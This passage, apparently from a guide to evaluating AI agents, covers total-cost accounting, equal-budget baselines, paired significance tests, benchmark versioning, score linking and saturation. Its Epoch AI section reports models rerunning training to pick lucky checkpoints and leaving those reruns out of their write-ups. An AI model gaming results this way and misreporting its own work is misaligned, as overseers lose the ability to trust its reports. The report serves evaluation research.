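The best of the published agents was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared a new agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval. Researchers had therefore been crediting planning and reflection with gains that retrying could have produced. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether these techniques help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

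Retrying can keep raising a score even after thousands of attempts. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

For the invented benchmark, the evaluator should run at least the plain model with one attempt, the plain model with retries, and escalation from a cheap model. When there are retries, the evaluator should choose among the answers using a method a real user would also have, such as running the project's public tests. Counting a bug as solved whenever any attempt passes the hidden tests amounts to choosing the answer with tests that no user has.

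### The total-cost rule

The cost of a result is everything that somebody spent to get it. That includes failed attempts, the step that selects an answer, every call to a grader along the way, every tuning run and every hour of human help. For $n$ items with $k$ attempts each,

$$C = F + n(kc + s) + hw$$

where $F$ is the cost of tuning, $c$ the cost of one attempt, $s$ the cost of selecting an answer for one item, $h$ the hours of human help and $w$ the hourly wage. Grader calls belong in $F$ if the developer made them while tuning, and in $c$ or $s$ if the system makes them while working. The evaluator's final grading is the same for every system, so it can go in a separate line.

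Suppose the new agent makes four attempts at $3 each on each of 500 holdout bugs, then spends $1 per bug choosing the best repair. The developer also spent $5,000 on tuning. The total is $5,000 + 500 × (4 × $3 + $1) = $11,500, and the agent solves 300 bugs. The baseline makes one $2 attempt per bug, costs $1,000 in total and solves 270.

The full costs differ by a factor of 11.5, but a chart of the price per attempt would show only $3 against $2. Per solved bug, the new agent costs $38.33 and the baseline $3.70. Even that comparison favors the new agent, because the baseline would also solve most of the same bugs. The 30 extra bugs the new agent solves cost an extra $10,500, or $350 each.

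Such accounts can easily leave out human help. If an engineer earning $60 an hour spent three minutes per bug choosing among the four repairs, that would add 25 hours and $1,500.

### Giving the baseline the same budget

An extra bug may be worth $350, but not if the baseline could get the same result for the same money. A budget of $11,500 comes to $23 per bug, enough for the baseline to make 11 attempts at $2 each and run the same $1 selection step.

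Only a real run can show how many bugs the baseline would then solve. For illustration, suppose its model always repairs 230 of the bugs, never repairs 170, and has a 40% chance per attempt on the remaining 100. With one attempt, it solves 230 + 40 = 270. With 11, it produces at least one correct repair for nearly all of those 100 bugs. If the selection step picks a correct repair for 70% of the bugs that have one, the results are:

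| System | Total cost | Bugs solved | Cost per solved bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 attempt | $1,000 | 270 | $3.70 |
| Baseline, 4 attempts and selection | $4,500 | 291 | $15.46 |
| Baseline, 6 attempts and selection | $6,500 | 297 | $21.89 |
| Baseline, 11 attempts and selection | $11,500 | 300 | $38.33 |
| New agent | $11,500 | 300 | $38.33 |

The new agent's lead shrinks to 9 bugs when the baseline gets the same number of attempts, and disappears when the baseline has the same budget. If the baseline's selection step were worse, the new agent would keep some of its lead. If that step picked an attempt at random, extra attempts wouldn't help the baseline.

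Plotting bugs solved against cost gives a *cost-accuracy frontier* (also called a Pareto frontier), the line through the best results available at each cost. A system is off the frontier if another system, or a mixture of systems, solves more bugs for the same money. Mixtures count because anyone can make one. For example, a user could run the one-attempt baseline on two thirds of the bugs and the 11-attempt baseline on the rest, which would cost $4,500 and solve 280 bugs. The four-attempt baseline solves 291 for the same price, so it is on the frontier.

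### How evaluators report cost

The 2024 study drew such frontiers for one small benchmark. Much of the same team then did so on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), running nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, and the most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% for about a fifth of the price.

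More reasoning didn't reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the harness, but the two runs also used different models, so we can't attribute the whole cost difference to the harness. They found that Claude models did better in one of these harnesses and OpenAI models in the other. A common harness may therefore favor some models over others, a problem that CAIS's figures also raise.

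ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and joins the results of one model at different reasoning levels with a line. Entrants in its Kaggle competition work under a much tighter limit of $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle, so the chart labels them separately. In September 2026, ARC Prize published these scores and total costs for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3:

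| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that preserves reasoning | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Higher effort generally cost less, because the model finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls. Nobody could have predicted that from the price per token. Of these eight results, only the 98.6% and 99.9% results are on the frontier.

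Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines several evaluations into one index and also measures cost per task. The tasks differ so much that the average cost depends on how they are weighted. According to the counts in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, one run of version 5.0 of the index involves about 6,250 attempts. About 4,000 of these are single questions from two evaluations that make up a quarter of the index. The rest include office and coding tasks that take many steps. A plain average over all attempts would mostly reflect the cheap questions, while an average using the index's own weights would mostly reflect the long tasks. Anyone who quotes a cost per task should therefore say which average they used.

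Cost also matters to developers testing a small change to their own agent. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing such changes on a fixed budget, reports the score and the recorded model cost of every evaluation, because a change that only makes the agent cheaper may be the improvement the developer wanted.

### Testing the difference item by item

The new agent solved 300 bugs and the one-attempt baseline 270. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator lines up the two systems' results on each bug:

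| | Baseline passes | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| New agent passes | 235 | 65 |
| New agent fails | 35 | 165 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 100 bugs on which the systems disagree. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the split would be close to 50–50. Let $b$ be the number of bugs that only the new agent solves and $c$ the number that only the baseline solves. The test statistic is

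$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{65-35}{\sqrt{100}} = 3.0$$

Equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 1,000. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and treated 60% and 54% as results from separate sets of bugs, $z$ would be 1.9, too low to be significant at the usual 5% level. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

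McNemar's test assumes independent items. If the differences within repositories have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, $z$ falls to about 2.1. The gap is still significant at the 5% level, but the 95% range for the true difference is now 0.6 to 11.4 points, or about 3 to 57 extra bugs. Each extra bug could therefore cost from about $180 to more than $3,000, so the $350 figure should be reported with this range.

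A statistically significant gap probably isn't due to luck, but the comparison can still be unfair. Giving one system four attempts and the other only one would produce a gap that isn't due to luck. The evaluator should repeat the significance test against the baseline that has an equal budget.

Running two systems many times on all 500 bugs is expensive, so an evaluator may want to stop early. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. A partial run of the invented benchmark should therefore include bugs from every repository.

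### Falling prices, tokens and tuning costs

Dollar costs go out of date quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses cost data from Artificial Analysis, puts the latest year's drop at about 30-fold.

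Today's price matters even if an $11,500 result costs under $1,000 next year, because the baseline will get cheaper too. If both prices fall at the same rate, the new agent will still cost 11.5 times as much as the baseline. And the part of its cost that pays for engineers won't fall with the price of computing.

The baseline and the new agent need prices from the same day because AI prices are falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the decline at about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, an agent priced in July could look 72% cheaper than a baseline priced in January just because cheaper models had come out in between.

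Recording tokens makes it possible to recalculate old costs at new prices, and token counts don't change when prices are cut. The price of o3, which Kapoor and colleagues tested for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had dropped by 80% since its release. But a token from one model may cost 100 times as much as a token from another, so buyers still need costs in dollars. Counting tokens instead of dollars can also change which models look efficient. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when measured in tokens, but in only one when measured in dollars.

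Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers and buyers need different measures of cost. Researchers who study what makes a model better need a measure that stays fixed and doesn't reward a company for having cheap servers, while buyers need to know what they will pay. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the developer Mistral for advertising a model by its number of active parameters (those used to process each token). By that measure, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B should have cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company charged twice as much for it. The safest practice is to publish the cost in dollars, with the date and provider, along with the number of input and output tokens.

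Developers may also object to charging $5,000 of tuning to a test of 500 bugs, when the agent might go on to repair 100,000. They have a point. Spread over 10,000 bugs, the tuning adds only 50 cents to the $13 that each bug costs to run. Compared with the 11-attempt baseline, which costs $23 per bug and needs no tuning, the new agent breaks even at

$$\frac{5{,}000}{23-13} = 500 \text{ bugs}$$

and is cheaper from then on. But the baseline with six attempts also costs $13 per bug and solves 297 of the 500, so a heavy user would be paying the tuning bill for an advantage of about half a point.

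Kapoor and colleagues spent money up front to find shorter prompts that were just as accurate on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The shorter prompts cut the running cost by 53% with one model and 41% with another, and the savings covered the initial spending after 1,350 questions.

The number of tasks to spread the tuning cost over is partly a guess, because a developer who switches to a new model may have to tune again. The evaluator should therefore list the tuning cost separately and give the total cost per task at a few volumes, such as 500 and 10,000 tasks, instead of letting the developer choose one.

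### Comparing systems with people

A human baseline has to meet the same conditions, but it seldom does. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which agents train small language models to do better on tests. The best agent scored 23.2%, while human teams who had trained the same models at their own labs, with access to the labs' staff, data and computers, scored 51.1%. The comparison shows how far the agents were from professional results, but not whether a person would have beaten them under the agents' limits.

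*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses eight AI research tasks to measure how well a model designs experiments and learns from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries out the experiments so that coding skill doesn't affect the result. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 processor use or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert run.

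Using the best expert as the baseline makes it harder to beat, because selection bias favours the people. That caution is reasonable when claiming that a model exceeds experts. A claim that a model failed to match people would need a comparison with an average expert, or between the best expert and the best of as many model runs as there were experts.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for the last stage of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a successful method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out too late for either model to have trained on it, and neither model had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong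 existing method to improve on.

Fable 5 made no real gain over the existing method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and most of that seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to.

Both models had reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score best. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. Epoch could discount the false gains only because it had a record of every run.

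Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. These two models had information that the first two lacked, so their scores aren't evidence of progress in inventing methods. But they still fell short of the original, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

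The human side of this comparison is less complete, because SDPO is a single method that Epoch chose after it had worked. Nobody has counted the hours and processor time that its inventors spent, or the ideas that other researchers tried in the same months without success. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't produce an advance of that quality on that budget. To find out whether a typical researcher could, someone would have to give several researchers who don't know SDPO the same starting method and the same 3,000 hours.

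## Numbering versions, comparing scores across them and retiring a benchmark

A fair comparison also requires testing both systems on the same version of the benchmark. Makers have to change their benchmarks because items leak, tests turn out to be faulty and tasks become too easy for newer systems. After each change, someone has to decide whether earlier scores can still be compared with new ones.

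### Which changes need a new version

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) sets out a versioning rule for its benchmark of machine-learning methods that detect faults in power grids. The version number covers everything that determines whether two scores are comparable, so it must change if the makers alter the labels, the samples that count, the list of possible answers, the measurements a method may use, how the recordings are cut into pieces, the metric or the split. New grids, baselines and optional tests don't require a new version if they leave the existing parts unchanged.

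The rule applies to each part separately. Version 1.1.0 of EvEMTBench has new splits for training on some grids and testing on others, so results that depend on those splits are labelled 1.1.0. The splits for training and testing on the same grid did not change, so their results are still labelled 1.0.0. This works because EvEMTBench reports every task separately. If it published one overall average, a change to any part would change that average.

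An agent benchmark needs a longer list, because the harness, the limits and the grader also affect the score. For the invented benchmark, the list could be:

| Change | What the evaluator has to do with old results |
|---|---|
| New weights for the repositories, or items removed | Recalculate scores from the stored item results |
| A corrected hidden test, or a new grader model | Regrade the stored repairs |
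| New instructions, tools, time limit or number of attempts | Run the systems again |
| Items added or replaced | Run the systems on the new items |
| A new harness | Run the systems again, or show with several of them that scores stay the same |
| New baselines, a separate optional set, or corrections to the documentation | Nothing |

Readers can see which of these has happened from a three-part version number. The first number would change when systems have to be run again, the second when the evaluator can regrade or recalculate from stored results, and the third when no score can change. Correcting the tests for 40 faulty items would change version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, and replacing three leaked repositories would change it to 2.0.0. Scores would be comparable only if the first two numbers matched.

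Version numbers follow no common convention, though, so readers have to check what changed. When METR moved its best-known measurement from version 1.0 to 1.1, it changed the harness, and more than half of the tasks in the new version were new or altered.

A company can withdraw or update a hosted grader model, so the evaluator should record the exact model version and prompt, and keep a few hundred answers that people have graded. Grading those answers with both the old and new models before the switch shows whether the new one is stricter, and whether it grades some systems differently from others.

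### What each release needs

Every release of the invented benchmark should come with:

- Frozen copies of the items, environments, tests, harness and grading instructions, with their hashes.
- A change log that gives each change, the reason for it and its effect on scores.
- Scores that carry a date and a version number.
- The stored answers and transcripts behind those scores, which can stay private.
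- New results for several older systems.

For each run, Oelhaf and colleagues also record the code version, software dependencies, model configuration and random seed, and whether the run passed the checks for leaks between training and test data.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example of such record-keeping. The page gives the results for versions 1.0 and 1.1, links to the data and lists every update by date. A March 2026 entry records the correction of a mistake in the statistical analysis. The correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and older models' results by less (METR, 2026). Because the results changed even though the tasks and the models' answers had not, the analysis code needs a version number as much as the tasks do.

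Stored transcripts are most valuable when the grader turns out to be wrong. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested a product that checks the data AI agents pass to one another and stops the work if it finds an error. The first version reported that the product improved results in all six workflows. An audit after publication found that three of the scoring programs had given full marks for any early stop, including false alarms.

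Elina regraded every saved transcript without running the agents again, reviewed all 94 stops by hand, and found that 35 were false alarms. With these counted as failed work, the product made results worse in four of the six workflows, and Elina withdrew the original claim. Elina has also fixed the faults that caused the false alarms. Measuring the effect of that fix takes new runs, because regrading can't show what the agents would have done if the product hadn't stopped them.

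Rerunning old systems is often the hardest requirement to meet, because companies withdraw old models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been near the frontier. METR ran two models on the new tasks in the old harness before their owner withdrew them. A benchmark maker should do the same whenever a company announces a withdrawal. It should also rerun a few models with downloadable weights, since downloaded copies can't be withdrawn.

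### Linking scores from two versions

*Linking* relates scores on two versions of a benchmark, through items that both versions contain or through systems that have run on both.

Suppose version 2 of the 500-item holdout set keeps 300 items from version 1 and replaces the other 200. An old system has run only on version 1 and a new system only on version 2:

| | 300 shared items | 200 other items | All 500 items |
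|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, version 1 | 150 (50%) | 120 (60%) | 270 (54%) |
| New system, version 2 | 165 (55%) | 80 (40%) | 245 (49%) |

The new system scores 5 points higher on the items that both systems attempted. Its total is 5 points lower because the replacement items are harder. If the systems disagree on 20% of the shared items, though, the standard error of the 5-point lead is 2.6 points, and the 95% range runs from about 0 to 10 points. Allowing for correlation between bugs from the same repository would widen that range.

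If the two versions share no items, the evaluator can run some systems on both. Suppose three systems score 40%, 50% and 60% on version 1, and 30%, 39% and 49% on version 2. A fourth system has run only on version 2, where it scores 70%, and the evaluator wants to estimate what it would have scored on version 1.

The first three systems lost about 11 points each, so adding 11 points gives 81%. But the same method would turn a score of 92% into 103%. Item response theory, the family of models to which NIST's mixed model belongs, avoids this by working with the logarithm of the odds of passing. If every item in version 2 is harder by the same amount, each system's log-odds fall by about the same amount:

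$$\log\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \log\frac{0.30}{0.70} = -0.41 + 0.85 = 0.44$$

For the other two systems, the drop is about 0.45. Adding 0.45 to the fourth system's log-odds of 0.85 gives 1.30, which corresponds to 79% on version 1. By the same conversion, a score of 92% becomes 95%. This shortcut ignores how much difficulty varies within each version. An evaluator with item-by-item results can instead fit the full model and estimate the difficulty of every item.

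Either kind of link can produce a misleading comparison. The shared items are the oldest in the benchmark, so they have had the most time to leak into training data. If the new system trained on 15 of the 300 shared bugs and would otherwise have failed them, its 5-point lead comes entirely from the leak. An evaluator should check whether a system's advantage is much larger on the shared items than on new ones of similar difficulty.

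Linking also assumes that the same items are hard for new systems as for old ones. The same assumption underlies methods that test a new model on a few items and predict its full score from earlier models' results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, warns that these methods can lose their advantage over plain random sampling when new models are much stronger than the old ones. Benchmark makers usually issue a new version to test such models.

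No formula can link scores from two versions that measure different abilities. If version 2 added tasks about designing new features, its scores would depend on a skill that version 1 didn't test.

### METR's time-horizon revision

METR's revision shows how badly a simple link can fail. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed the definition or human time estimate of 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

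Some of the results, in minutes, were:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Someone who had rerun only the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have concluded that horizons shrink by about a third on the new benchmark version, and converted GPT-5's 138 minutes to 89. Rerunning GPT-5 actually gave 214 minutes. An evaluator who uses other systems' results to convert scores between versions therefore needs some weak systems, some average ones and some near the top.

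These estimates are noisy, and most of the new ones lie within the old error ranges, but the shifts still changed the trend. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. From 2019 onwards, the doubling time was 196 days in both versions, but this agreement is less reassuring because both calculations use the same old estimates for the three earliest models.

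METR changed its harness at the same time, from its own software to one developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the new tasks, it ran some models with each combination of tasks and harness. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in the old harness and 78 in the new one. With the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in the old harness and 119 in the new one. Of the five models that METR compared on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in the old harness. METR concluded that the harness accounted for only a small part of the overall change.

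An outside analysis helps to explain why the horizons moved so much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them with item response theory and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two GPT-4 models lie in that 2 to 30 minute range, so their large percentage drops may reflect only a small difference in measured ability.

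*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons changed much more. For example, accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time thus seems fairly insensitive to how METR handles the human times, but METR's revision shows that it depends on the choice of tasks.

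The larger set soon became too easy as well. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The longer tasks extend the old scale, but the open-ended ones may test abilities it left out, which makes comparison with earlier horizons harder.

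### Terminal-Bench and the Intelligence Index

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, has also gone through several versions. Artificial Analysis now uses version 4.0 and lists version 2.1 and a harder variant, Terminal-Bench Hard, as legacy evaluations. It runs only 66 tasks in version 4.0, with three attempts at each. If a system's three attempts at a task usually have the same result, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points. A system's scores on versions 2.1 and 4.0 could therefore differ noticeably by chance, even if the two sets of tasks were equally hard on average.

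Such changes also affect any index that includes the benchmark. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, with two new benchmarks and upgrades to three others. The index now combines nine evaluations, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10%. If a model scored 80% on an old version of a benchmark with that weight and 50% on its replacement, the replacement alone would lower the model's index by 3 points. Index scores from before and after the update come from different tests, so showing them as one series requires rerunning every model on the new set.

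One part of the index may change even without a new version. AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks with a weight of 15%, rates models by comparing their work in pairs. Such a rating depends partly on which other models are compared, so it can change when a new model is added.

According to the weights Artificial Analysis publishes, 60% of the index comes from tests that are private or have held-out answers. AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Omniscience contribute 15% each, a set of physics problems 10% and a set of office-automation tasks 5%. Outsiders can't inspect those items to see whether a new version is harder or just different, so they depend on Artificial Analysis to run older models on both versions and publish the results.

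### Measuring saturation

Private tests don't stop a benchmark from becoming too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are that close together but not near the maximum, the benchmark has *stagnated*. It may become useful again when a new kind of model scores clearly higher than the others.

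To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a leaderboard, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. For a benchmark with $n$ items, their index is

$$S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

An index near 1 means the gap between the two scores is small compared with its standard error. The exponent $\alpha$ discounts benchmark size. With the default of 0.5, 500 items count as √500, or about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically.

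The discount makes a large difference. Take a benchmark with 500 items, a best score of 80% and a fifth-best score of 77%. With the default discount, the standard error is 12.3 points. The gap is then 0.24 standard errors, and the index is 0.94. Without the discount ($\alpha = 1$), the standard error is 2.6 points, the gap is 1.16 standard errors, and the index is 0.26. For the invented holdout set, a third answer makes more sense, because its 500 items are worth about 172 independent ones if the correlation within repositories is 0.1:

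| Items count as | Index | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (default discount) | 0.94 | Very high saturation |
| 172 (allowing for repositories) | 0.63 | Moderate saturation |
| 500 (no discount) | 0.26 | Low saturation |

This example isn't unusual. When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category (of five). When they calculated the index from the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases.

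A rule such as "retire the benchmark when the index reaches 0.7" would therefore depend mostly on a technical setting. With 500 items and a best score of 80%, the default index reaches 0.7 when the fifth-best model is within about 7.6 points of the best. Without the discount, the gap has to shrink to 1.5 points. Adding items also lowers the default index only slightly. With 2,000 items, the 3-point gap in the example would be statistically significant, but the default index would fall only from 0.94 to 0.89.

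The index doesn't measure the second condition either, because it takes the best score as the ceiling and so can't show how much room is left above it. With 500 items and the default discount, top scores of 50% and 47% give an index of 0.96, while 98% and 95% give 0.74. The benchmark with half its items still unsolved therefore looks more saturated than the one with almost none unsolved. The index is useful for comparing many benchmarks when only leaderboard scores are available, but someone who has the item-by-item results of one benchmark can measure its saturation better.

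### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports on new models and from widely cited papers. With the default settings, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in an analysis that considered all the factors together, age and the number of items had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with size is partly built in, because the formula includes the number of items and, even with the discount, gives a larger benchmark a lower index for the same scores.

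Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that age may still explain part of this difference.

The study found no advantage for private test sets, and its summary presents this as a challenge to a common assumption. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study leaves open whether private sets last longer. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the difference wouldn't have reached the usual 5% significance threshold.

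A private test set prevents some false gains, but secrecy alone is not enough, because a system that really learns to repair bugs will reach the top of a private benchmark too. Akhtar and colleagues stress that such saturation is good news, since it means models have mastered the task.

### Repairing, replacing and renewing items

The right response depends on why the scores have stopped separating the systems.

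If faulty tests are holding scores down, the maker should repair the items. In the earlier example, faulty tests capped scores at about 84%, and the best systems would bunch up just below that. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the plateau on SWE-bench Verified partly to the benchmark itself, which OpenAI dropped because of faulty tests and memorised fixes. Repairs take little work if the maker has stored the old answers and can regrade them, but they don't help with leaked items or make easy items harder.

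If items have leaked or developers have tuned on them too often, the maker can replace them with items from the reserve set. The reserve items come from the same random draw, so the new version should be about as hard as the old one. But the invented benchmark's reserve can replace only about a third of the holdout set, and only once.

Continuous renewal avoids that limit by collecting new items on a schedule. Every six months, the maker of the invented benchmark could replace 5 of the 25 holdout repositories with newly collected bugs and move the old ones to the development set. Consecutive versions would share 400 items, and no item would stay in the holdout set for more than two and a half years. Many of the new bugs would be more recent than the models' training data.

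Akhtar and colleagues recommend updates of this kind, though their evidence for them is a handful of examples rather than a measured effect. Renewal also has costs of its own:

- Someone has to prepare and audit 100 new items every six months, for as long as the benchmark runs.
- Errors in linking add up. If each link has an independent error of 1.5 points, a comparison across five links has an error of 1.5 × √5, or about 3.4 points.
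- Difficulty can drift, as it probably did in METR's revision. The maker should apply the original selection rule every time and change only the dates.
- The population itself can change. If maintainers use AI tools to fix easy bugs before anyone reports them, the bugs that do get reported in 2028 will be harder than those from 2025, even under the same rule.

The maker should rerun the same few downloadable models on every version. If their scores fall steadily, the items are getting harder.

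Renewal doesn't help when systems have mastered the task. If the best systems can repair 98% of bugs of this kind, they will also repair 98% of next year's. The maker then needs a harder population, such as bugs that took the maintainers more than a week to fix. That makes it a new benchmark, with its own definition and name.

### Retiring a benchmark on criteria set in advance

Akhtar and colleagues advise makers to write the rules for revision and retirement when they design the benchmark. By the time the question arises, a company whose model leads the ranking will want to keep it, and a company whose model has fallen behind will be quick to find faults. The rules for the invented benchmark could be:

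- Every six months, the evaluator compares the five best systems from different developers, item by item, with standard errors that allow for repositories.
- If the first and the fifth can't be told apart in two reviews in a row, engineers audit a random sample of the best system's failures.
- If most of those failures are the system's own mistakes, the benchmark has stagnated. It stays in use, and the maker adds repositories or runs to make it more precise.
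- If most of them come from faulty tests or instructions, the maker repairs the items and repeats the comparison.
- If the best system still passes more than 95% of the sound items after the repairs, the maker retires the benchmark as a ranking of leading systems.
- If leaked items make up more than a fifth of the set and the maker can't replace them within three months, the evaluator stops publishing new scores.

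The comparison uses a statistical test instead of a fixed number of points because the smallest detectable gap changes as scores rise. When two systems disagree on 20% of the 500 holdout items, the evaluator can reliably detect a difference of about 8 points, as calculated earlier. When scores are near the maximum, the systems might disagree on only 5% of items, and a difference of about 4 points is detectable. The thresholds of 95% and one fifth are judgement calls, and fixing them in advance matters more than their exact values.

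A retired benchmark can still be useful for weaker systems. METR's notice about measurements above 16 hours works as a partial retirement, since it leaves the shorter horizons in use. Once the invented benchmark is too easy for the leading systems, the evaluator could likewise keep using it to compare small, cheap models that repair half of the bugs. The evaluator should keep the old scores online with the retirement date and the reason.

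Before retiring the old benchmark, the evaluator should run current systems, both strong and weak, on it and its successor so that scores on the two can be compared. It will be too late to do this once companies start withdrawing those models.

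## Who owns the benchmark, who pays and what must be disclosed

Outsiders have to trust whoever holds the hidden items because they can't check whether the bugs are fair, whether the tests accept correct repairs, or whether a developer has already seen the answers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a private benchmark one curator controls the tasks, updates and scoring, so nobody else can tell whether a reported gain reflects ability or a favourable choice of items.

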